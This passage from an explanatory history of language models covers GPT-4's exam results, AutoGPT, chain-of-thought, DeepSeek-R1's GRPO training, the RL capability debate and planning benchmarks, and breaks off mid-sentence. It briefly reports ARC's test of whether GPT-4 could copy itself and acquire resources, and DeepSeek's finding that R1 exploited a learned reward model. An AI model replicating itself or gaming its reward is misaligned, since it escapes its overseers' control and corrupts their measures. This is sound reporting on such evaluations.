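On this evidence, RLHF in 2022 and 2023 mainly made existing ability usable. This made models far more useful to people who wanted a question answered, and it cost a tiny fraction of what a larger model would. RLHF can't explain why GPT-4 did so much better in exams than its predecessor.

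### GPT-4's gains and the bar exam

GPT-3.5 had gone through similar post-training, so most of the difference between the two models presumably came from pretraining.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 92.0% |

On MMLU, GPT-4 made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-3.5. The mathematics result somewhat overstates GPT-4's ability, because OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice questions in the pretraining text and let GPT-4 write out a chain of thought. In a separate comparison on users' requests, people preferred GPT-4's response to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. People had preferred InstructGPT to a well-prompted GPT-3 at about the same rate, even though those two models differed little in what they knew. Many everyday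 requests are so easy that a much more capable model can do little better on them.

GPT-4's most famous result was on the bar exam, which American law graduates must pass to practise. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, where GPT-3.5 had been around the bottom 10%. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the top-10% figure, which OpenAI's technical report does not cite. It most likely came from a chart for the February exam in Illinois, and most people who sit the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 ranks much higher among them than among test takers in general.

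| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row can be calculated from the one above it. Martínez estimates that 31% of first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and that 62% score below GPT-4. Among the 69% who pass, GPT-4 therefore outscores (62 − 31) / 69, or 45%. The paper's abstract gives 48%. These estimates assume that scores follow a bell curve, because the examiners publish no official percentiles.

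Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part and got nearly the same result, 75.6% correct compared with 75.7% originally. The essay scores are less certain. The lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays had no official rubric and no training as bar examiners. They compared the essays with published good answers whose scores were unknown.

GPT-4's score also depended on how the questions were asked. It got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer, and 79.5% when given detailed instructions and several worked examples. That 8.6-point gap is far larger than the 0.3-point difference between GPT-4 before and after RLHF, so even a model trained to follow instructions had ability that a plain request did not bring out.

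Even after the correction lowered its rank, GPT-4 scored far above GPT-3.5. Among first-time test takers, Martínez puts GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 above the median. The improvement was uneven across exams. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the writing section of the GRE, an American test for entry to graduate school, and stayed in the bottom quarter on an English literature exam.

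It is hard to say what produced these gains, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware, data or training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could calculate GPT-3's training compute from its published parameter and token counts, but they can only estimate GPT-4's, and they can't separate the effect of a larger run from that of better data or a better design. OpenAI did report that it had accurately predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. That suggests the scaling laws still held, but it doesn't show how much compute GPT-4 used.

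### The first autonomous agents

Once models followed instructions, people tried giving them whole projects. In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free scaffold that ran GPT-4 in a loop as an agent. The user typed in a goal, such as researching a market and writing a report, and GPT-4 could search the web and save files to reach it. The loop was much like that of today's coding agents, but OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 for long runs of tool use.

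AutoGPT attracted enormous interest but finished few long tasks. Users found that it repeated searches or wandered off into side tasks. GPT-4's standard context window held only about 8,000 tokens, so long runs soon exceeded it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a more careful test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. The center put early versions of GPT-4 in a loop where they could run code. These versions were ineffective at copying themselves to other computers and acquiring resources. The released model was somewhat stronger than they were.

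Simple arithmetic explains much of the trouble. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails nearly two-thirds of 100-step tasks, assuming errors are independent. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 90% of the time. A gain of less than one percentage point per step can therefore make an unreliable agent useful, even though it would barely change the score on a benchmark of short questions.

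The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs them. Real errors tend to cluster in tasks that are hard for the model. The average would still be 99% per step if steps never failed in half the tasks and succeeded 98% of the time in the other half. But 57% of 100-step tasks would now succeed.

Fixing mistakes matters even more. An agent that notices and fixes half of its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step and finishes 61% of the time. If it fixes nine in ten, the effective rate falls to 0.1% and it finishes 90% of the time.

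Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the same formula in 2023 to argue that language models were a dead end, counting every token as a step. At 99% accuracy per token, the formula predicts that a 1,000-token answer would be right about once in 23,000 attempts, but GPT-4 regularly wrote good answers of that length. The prediction fails because most tokens carry almost no risk of error and a model can correct its earlier mistakes.

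However, the assumption that agents do not correct their errors was roughly true in 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists among the model's weaknesses that it did not learn from experience or take care to double-check its work. If step 12 produced a wrong result, that result stayed in the text, and the model used it at step 13 as if it were correct.

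## o1 and DeepSeek-R1: reasoning trained by reinforcement learning (2024–2025)

RLHF rewards responses that people like, and a person reading a long solution to a mathematics problem can easily miss a mistake in the middle. OpenAI used a different kind of reinforcement learning for o1, released in September 2024, to teach the model to write a long chain of thought and correct its own mistakes. OpenAI published o1's results but few details of the training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which had similar scores, and described how it made the model. Both models build on a 2022 finding that involved no training.

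### Chain-of-thought prompting

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave existing models school mathematics problems, with eight solved problems in the prompt as examples. In the ordinary version, each example had only a question and an answer. In the other version, the researchers wrote a few steps before each answer, and the models then wrote steps of their own. On GSM8K, a set of word problems, the results were:

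| Model | Answer only | Steps first |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |

PaLM's 56.9% slightly beat the previous best score of 55%, which came from a model trained on such problems. Small models didn't benefit from writing out steps, because their steps were fluent but made no sense. The steps also didn't help on the easiest problems, which needed only one calculation. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on those with or without them.

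A chain of thought also gives a model more computation, since the network runs once for every token it writes. To test whether the extra computation alone was enough, the team had LaMDA write a row of dots instead of the steps. On a task that required joining the last letters of two names, LaMDA scored 5.8% with no steps, 77.5% with steps and 7.2% with dots. It scored zero when it wrote the steps after the answer. So the content of the steps mattered, and the model could use it only if the steps came before the answer.

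Of 50 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, 46% were almost right, with a slip such as a miscalculation or one missing step. A model that checked its work might have caught some of these. Supervised training on more examples of good solutions is a limited way to teach this. As Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) point out in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, the model predicts each token after a correct beginning during supervised training, but in use it continues from its own text, mistakes included, so it gets little practice at recovering from them. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts.

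### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models made from V3-Base. For R1-Zero, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without showing it any example solutions first. R1 went through several further stages.

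One round of R1-Zero's training went like this:

1. The model wrote 16 answers to the same question, each with its reasoning between two markers and a final answer after it.
2. A program checked each answer. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, and there was a second reward for using the markers properly.
3. The algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rest of its group.
4. It adjusted the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

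The third step gives the method its name, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The "advantage" of answer i, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Take a group of eight answers, of which two are correct, and ignore the reward for format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The sizes change with the difficulty of the question:

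| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success or failure therefore has a large effect on training. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. Training reinforces every token in a correct answer equally, including tokens in useless detours. Over millions of answers this should largely even out, because useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

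InstructGPT's algorithm, PPO, normally trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This is difficult when later parts of an answer may retract earlier ones. GRPO omits this network, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's comparison on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage is practical. Like InstructGPT, DeepSeek penalized the model for drifting from a reference model, but it replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from its starting point.

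DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs. The same thing happened when it used a reward model to make R1 more helpful. The reward kept rising while R1's results on programming contests got worse, so DeepSeek used such rewards only in the last 400 steps of its training.

The need for reliable checks narrowed the choice of training tasks. The questions included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily verify them.

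### Scores on competition mathematics

AIME is an exam for strong mathematics students at American high schools. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to check. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt at each. OpenAI gives 12% in one place and 9.3% in another for GPT-4o, its general model at the time.

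R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% before reinforcement learning to 77.9% after 10,400 training steps, during which it generated about 5.3 million answers. The starting score was low partly because a base model only continues text. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same base model with more conventional post-training, scored 39.2%, so ordinary post-training could account for up to 24 points of the 62-point gain.

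Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the rest. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematics texts from the pretraining data because they overlapped with test questions, though it concedes that rephrased questions may remain. A Chinese mathematics olympiad from late 2024 is a better check on this, because V3-Base's training text ends in July 2024. R1-Zero solved 88.1% of the olympiad's problems, compared with 43.2% for V3.

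R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after about step 8,000. R1-Zero's post-training included no examples of this behavior, although its pretraining text contained plenty of mathematical reasoning and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. By contrast, DeepSeek deliberately used edited examples to make R1 reason in a chatty first person, because users found that style more engaging. DeepSeek warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

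R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was bad at following instructions about format, scoring 46.6% on a test of this. Training the base model on the few thousand edited, readable solutions instead raised that score to 71.7% but lowered the AIME score to 59.0%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then raised the AIME score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1.

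Outside mathematics, the gains were uneven. On a set of very hard science questions, o1 answered 92.8% of the physics questions correctly, compared with 59.5% for GPT-4o. In biology, the score rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. This may be because physics questions need more calculation, while biology questions depend more on knowing the facts. For some kinds of writing, people did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* reports only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

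### Buying accuracy with inference compute

OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on AIME rose smoothly with training compute and with the compute spent on each answer. Its charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times as much compute. Longer reasoning also helped R1-Zero. When DeepSeek raised the maximum length of its answers from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of training, their length and accuracy both jumped.

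A model can also use more computation by answering the same question many times and taking the most common answer. With 64 attempts per problem, o1's AIME score rose from 74% to 83%, or about 1.5 points for each doubling of computation. The same method raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Voting works when the wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer can then be the most common even if the model finds it less than half the time, but it fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. On the science questions, 64 votes raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

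A better way of choosing among attempts helps more. o1 reached 93% on AIME when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 attempts. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. Picking the 50 submissions at random from its attempts would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could write gold-medal programs, but OpenAI didn't have a good enough way to find them within the 50-submission limit.

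### Separating the training from the size of the model

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, includes two pairs of models that help isolate the effect of reasoning training.

| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6–135.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
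| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |

DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model, so the 6.6-point gap between them can't come from pretraining. The gap is about as large as the gain that the best models without reasoning training made in a year. R1 improved most on tasks where long reasoning helps. It scored about twice as high as V3 on AIME and outperformed 96% of the people in a series of programming contests, while V3 outperformed 59%. R1 scored only 2.3 points higher than V3 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and about four points lower on short factual questions in Chinese.

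Still, R1 differed from V3 in more than reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained R1 on about 800,000 example responses, of which about 600,000 were reasoning solutions written by an earlier version of R1 and filtered for correctness. R1 writes far more tokens before it answers, so it used more inference compute in the comparison. DeepSeek had also used solutions from an early R1 model in V3's post-training, which probably narrowed the gap. A revised V3 from March 2025, with the same base model but different post-training, scored 137.1. Better post-training therefore closed about 60% of the gap to R1 without turning V3 into a reasoning model.

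OpenAI built GPT-4.5 using the older approach, with a much larger pretraining run and no reasoning training. It scored five points below o1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. This pair is less well matched, since o1 uses more computation on each answer, and OpenAI has not said which base model it used for o1 or how much compute either model took. The index may also favour o1, because many hard benchmarks test mathematics, science and programming, where answers are easy to check.

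A larger pretraining run still produced a clear gain, with GPT-4.5 scoring 8.3 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. But o1 scored 13.3 points above GPT-4o, and reasoning training was probably far cheaper than a pretraining run of GPT-4.5's size.

### New ability, or ability the base model already had

In 2022 OpenAI argued that RLHF brought out abilities GPT-3 already had. Researchers have debated whether the same is true of RL with verifiable rewards. The question matters more for this kind of RL, because if it only brings out abilities learned in pretraining, its gains should eventually stop.

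The main evidence on the sceptical side comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. It now does better on a single attempt, but the base model can solve both problems if given enough attempts.

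| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| pass@256 | over 99% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made the models much more reliable but narrowed what they can do. Yue and colleagues found that the base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used, and concluded that the base model limits what reasoning the trained model can do. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, could introduce new patterns of reasoning.

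A high pass@k can also come from luck. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. A base model that narrows the answer down a little before guessing will do better, even if it never produces a valid solution. In a 2025 reply, Wen and colleagues argued that RL with verifiable rewards does make the reasoning itself correct more often.

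Other replies concern the length of training and the choice of problems. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged training lets models solve problems that were out of reach for the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same case for a curriculum, a planned choice and order of training problems. GRPO's formula suggests why both might matter. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a success only 1.6% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. Once it gets better at easier problems of the same kind, its success rate on the hard one may rise to one in 20, and then more than half the groups contain a success.

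*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examined how reinforcement learning had changed the weights of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The weights form large tables, and describing a change to a table of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns takes 16 million numbers. The researchers replaced each change with the best approximation that uses only one number per row and one per column, 8,000 in all. The simplified models reached about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy. Supervised training and distillation changed the weights ten to a hundred times as much, and such a simple approximation could not replace those changes. This agrees with the finding that distillation can add what reinforcement learning doesn't, although a small change to the weights can have large effects.

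Du, Tang and colleagues (September 2026) followed a model with 1.5 billion parameters through its training in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They used a second network to split the model's internal activity into recognisable features, such as one that is active at the start of a new step. Only about ten features changed much, and the ones that grew stronger mostly involved arithmetic signs, formula layout and breaks between steps.

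The researchers then strengthened those features in the base model by hand, without reinforcement learning. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the trained model's 17.5%, but the share that was correct in any format hardly changed. Most of the early gain came from presenting answers in a way the checking program could read. With 2,000 more steps of training, the share correct in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, a real gain in reasoning. Du and colleagues tested 29 problems that a related model had solved only after reinforcement learning, and found that its base model could solve all of them when given 64 attempts at each.

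The evidence for the sceptical view is good for small models, short training and fairly easy problems, but weaker for o1 and R1. R1 is hundreds of times larger than Du's models, o1's size is undisclosed, and their developers trained both on far harder questions. Formatting can't explain why R1 scored twice as high as V3 on AIME, since V3 could already format its answers.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking the base model can produce any correct solution. In practice, a solution is useful only if it turns up within a practical number of attempts and someone can recognise it. Greater reliability can also create abilities that nobody would have found by sampling. A model that solves each of ten subproblems 20% of the time completes the whole task about once in ten million attempts.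 If training raises its success rate on each subproblem to 95%, it completes the whole task 60% of the time.

### Answers without a long chain of thought

Models that answer directly have improved too, which suggests that training taught models more than how to write at length. In July 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba released two versions of its model Qwen3-235B. The version that reasons at length before answering scores 144.8 on Epoch's index. The version that answers directly scores 139.0, about the same as R1, which needed a long chain of thought to reach that score six months earlier.

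The gap remains, however. GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI built for quick answers and released in May 2026, scores 143.6, slightly above o1, while the full GPT-5.5 scores 158.7. These comparisons don't isolate silent reasoning, because a model that answers directly may still write out some steps in its answer, and the two versions may differ in other ways. A stricter test would forbid all intermediate steps, as Wei and colleagues did with their rows of dots.

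### How fast reinforcement learning grew

DeepSeek used about 147,000 chip-hours to train R1 to reason, most of them for R1-Zero, and puts the cost at $294,000. It had reported about 2.8 million hours on the same type of chip for V3, the model it started from. The reinforcement learning and data preparation therefore took about 5% as much chip time as training V3. Their share of arithmetic operations was probably even smaller, because reinforcement learning requires the model to generate text token by token, which uses chips less efficiently than training on existing text.

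A developer in that position can increase reinforcement learning tenfold while raising the total cost by only about half. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. o3 scores 147.1 on Epoch's index, 4.4 points above o1. In July 2025, xAI said it had run the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining.

Compute for reinforcement learning could not keep growing that fast. Starting from 5% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase brings it to about half of pretraining compute, and a second brings it to about five times as much. After that, it can grow only as fast as a company's total compute. The best score on Epoch's index still rose at a steady rate from o1's first release to June 2026, when it reached 162.5. A slowdown after 2025 would have been expected, because o1's accuracy rose by similar amounts each time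 compute was multiplied by the same factor. Either developers found ways to get more out of the same compute, or other improvements sustained the gains.

Slow checking, as well as compute, limited reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did little of it on software engineering because checking a single attempt took too long. V3 repaired 42.0% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified and R1 repaired 49.2%, a small gain compared with the one in mathematics.

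## Planning puzzles, and plans found inside models

A plan for a puzzle is much easier to check than a software repair, because a short program can simulate each move and show almost immediately whether the plan works. Researchers have therefore used puzzles since 2022 to test whether language models can plan.

### Blocksworld and how a program checks a plan

Blocksworld is a puzzle about rearranging blocks on a table with a hand that holds one block at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. There are four kinds of move:

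- pick up a block from the table, if the hand is empty and nothing is on the block
- put the held block down on the table
- unstack a block from another one, under the same conditions as picking up
- stack the held block on a block that has nothing on it

This plan works:

| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | The hand holds C |
| Put down C | All three blocks are on the table |
| Pick up B | The hand holds B |
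| Stack B on C | B is on C |
| Pick up A | The hand holds A |
| Stack A on B | A is on B, and B is on C |

After the second move, B has to go onto C before A goes onto B. Putting A on B first would achieve half the goal, but A would have to come off again before B could go onto C.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the usual definition of a valid plan. Let s₀ be the starting state and a₁, a₂, … the moves. The state after move t is

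sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

where γ stands for the rules and has no value if the move is illegal. A plan is valid if every move is legal and the last state satisfies the goal. The checking program just calculates each state in turn. If a plan began with "pick up A", the program would reject it immediately, since C is on A. Any valid plan passes, including one that nobody has written before.

The web contains many solved Blocksworld problems, so a model might pass a Blocksworld test by recalling them. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from Arizona State University, therefore includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. It keeps the same puzzles but renames the moves and conditions with unrelated words, so "unstack" might become "feast". The prompt still states all the rules. A model that works from those rules should do almost as well as on the original, while one that relies on familiar phrases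 should fail. The test is imperfect because the strange names also make the puzzle harder to keep track of, and a model may still recognize the original puzzle.

### Scores from GPT-3 to 2026

The PlanBench team first tried an InstructGPT model and GPT-4, and called them "pretty ineffective" at reasoning about actions and change. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, later ran many models on 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 moves. These are the results without a solved example in the prompt:

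| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

Meta's Llama 3.1 was the best of the models without reasoning training. Its score and GPT-4's fell almost to zero after the renaming, which is strong evidence that both models depended on familiar words. Even when the prompt explained what each strange word stood for, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the puzzles.

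o1-preview, an early version of o1, did far better. But it too lost accuracy with each disguise, and solved only 37.3% when the names were random strings. On 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which needed at least 20 moves, it solved 23.6%. The team also gave it 100 problems with impossible goals. It identified 27% of them as unsolvable and wrote out a complete, necessarily wrong plan for 54%.

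o1-preview was also expensive, at $42 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every solvable problem in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

A later version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for two newer models on Mystery Blocksworld. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of the problems by itself, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. GPT-5.4's score is odd, because the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77% across four PlanBench tasks, compared with 28% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 probably ran with little or no reasoning. The team also used a language model to compare each plan with a reference answer, which is less reliable than checking plans with a program.

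The most demanding test is in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), which has since been updated with newer models. The researchers generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers gave three leading planning programs 30 minutes per task.

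| Model or program | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best planning program) | 234 | 234 |

The large jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, which came out about four months later, mostly reflects the difference between models without and with reasoning training. R1, which had reasoning training, came out before GPT-4.1 and solved almost eight times as many tasks. The gain since R1 is therefore a better measure of the pace in 2025 and early 2026.

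Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planning program is small and depends on the mix of tasks. It beat all three programs on four kinds of task and lost to at least one of them on the other four. On Rovers, a task about exploring a planet, it solved 16 problems and the best program solved 34. The programs also needed only one processor core and remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan.

Renaming now makes little difference to the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its reasoning shows that it often recognised Blocksworld and three other renamed puzzles from their structure, but it never recognised the other four kinds. After renaming, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 on the puzzles it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. If its success came from recalling familiar puzzles, it should have lost more on the ones it didn't recognise.

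Some of the valid plans were very long, including one of 1,729 moves that GPT-5 found for a lift that picks up and delivers passengers. If errors were independent and never corrected, a model would have to get each move right 99.96% of the time to have a 50% chance of getting them all right. Repetitive moves make this easier than that figure suggests, but GPT-4-era models failed on plans of a dozen moves.

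### Kambhampati's argument that language models can't plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, who helped to build PlanBench, has been a leading sceptic. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), by Kambhampati and colleagues, argues that language models can't plan or check plans by themselves, but can help by suggesting plans if a separate program with a correct model of the task checks each one.

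Part of the argument is that a network does roughly the same amount of calculation for every token, however hard the problem is, while finding a plan can take a search that grows very quickly with the number of objects. On this view, the network can't be reasoning properly, so it must be retrieving something similar from its training data.

That is a good objection to a model that answers at once, but a reasoning model can use more computation on a harder problem by writing a longer chain of thought. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Within a week of o1-preview's release, Kambhampati's own group, which had called earlier models approximate retrievers, described o1 as an approximate reasoner.

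Kambhampati's position was largely right about the models of 2022 to 2024, and the renamed puzzles were a good way to show it. It is now wrong as a general claim about language models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 disguised tasks without an outside checker or any other tool.

The advice to use a checker has lasted better. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed on 115 of the 360 ordinary tasks, and a user can't easily tell a wrong plan of 200 moves from a right one. If a model finds a valid plan in half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, then with a checker and ten attempts it would succeed 99.9% of the time and never hand over an invalid plan. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), a checker ensured that any plan accepted from o1 was valid, and it raised the number of problems o1 solved. La Malfa and colleagues went further by having the model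 only describe the task formally and a planning program do the search. This raised GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%, but made no real difference to Gemini 3 Flash's.

### "The Illusion of Thinking" and the replies

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models had a similar weakness. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

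- Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one
- River Crossing, in which n actors and their n agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces swap places along a line
- Blocksworld

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models with and without reasoning, such as R1 and V3, and two modes of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On harder ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds scored zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help.

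Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. One objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat for three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Another was that a full answer to Tower of Hanoi may exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so at about 10 tokens per move, 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. This is weak evidence of planning, because that program appears in many textbooks and Lawsen ran only a few trials.

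The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the Apple team removed the impossible cases from a revised version. The team pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves. Output limits explain much less, because the models began to fail at Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks, far below the limit, as Lawsen acknowledged. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40.

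However, the share of puzzles solved can collapse without a sudden loss of ability. R1 solved 18% of the puzzles with eight disks, about what we would expect from a model that got each move right 99.3% of the time and made errors independently. At the same accuracy per move, that model would solve 3% with nine disks and 0.1% with ten, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. This can't be the whole explanation, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

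In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time from the current position. The model still struggled with about eight or more disks. For River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles, and the model reliably moved 100 pairs across with a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves solve the puzzle. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

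The Apple study found weaknesses in the models of early 2025, but it went too far in describing them as "fundamental barriers". On Corrêa's much larger Blocksworld problems, R1 solved 19 of 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34. Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom. This simple method takes little search but requires tracking hundreds of moves without error, which the Apple team had found the earlier models couldn't do.

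### A rhyme chosen before the line

All these plans appear in the model's output, but a network might also prepare for later words internally. Anthropic's researchers looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the results in March 2025 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's online research series. They asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic, the researchers had expected the model to write word by word, without much forethought until it needed the rhyme.

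They split the model's internal activity into features, as Du and colleagues later did with a much smaller model. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. That alone doesn't show that the model used them, so the researchers changed them:

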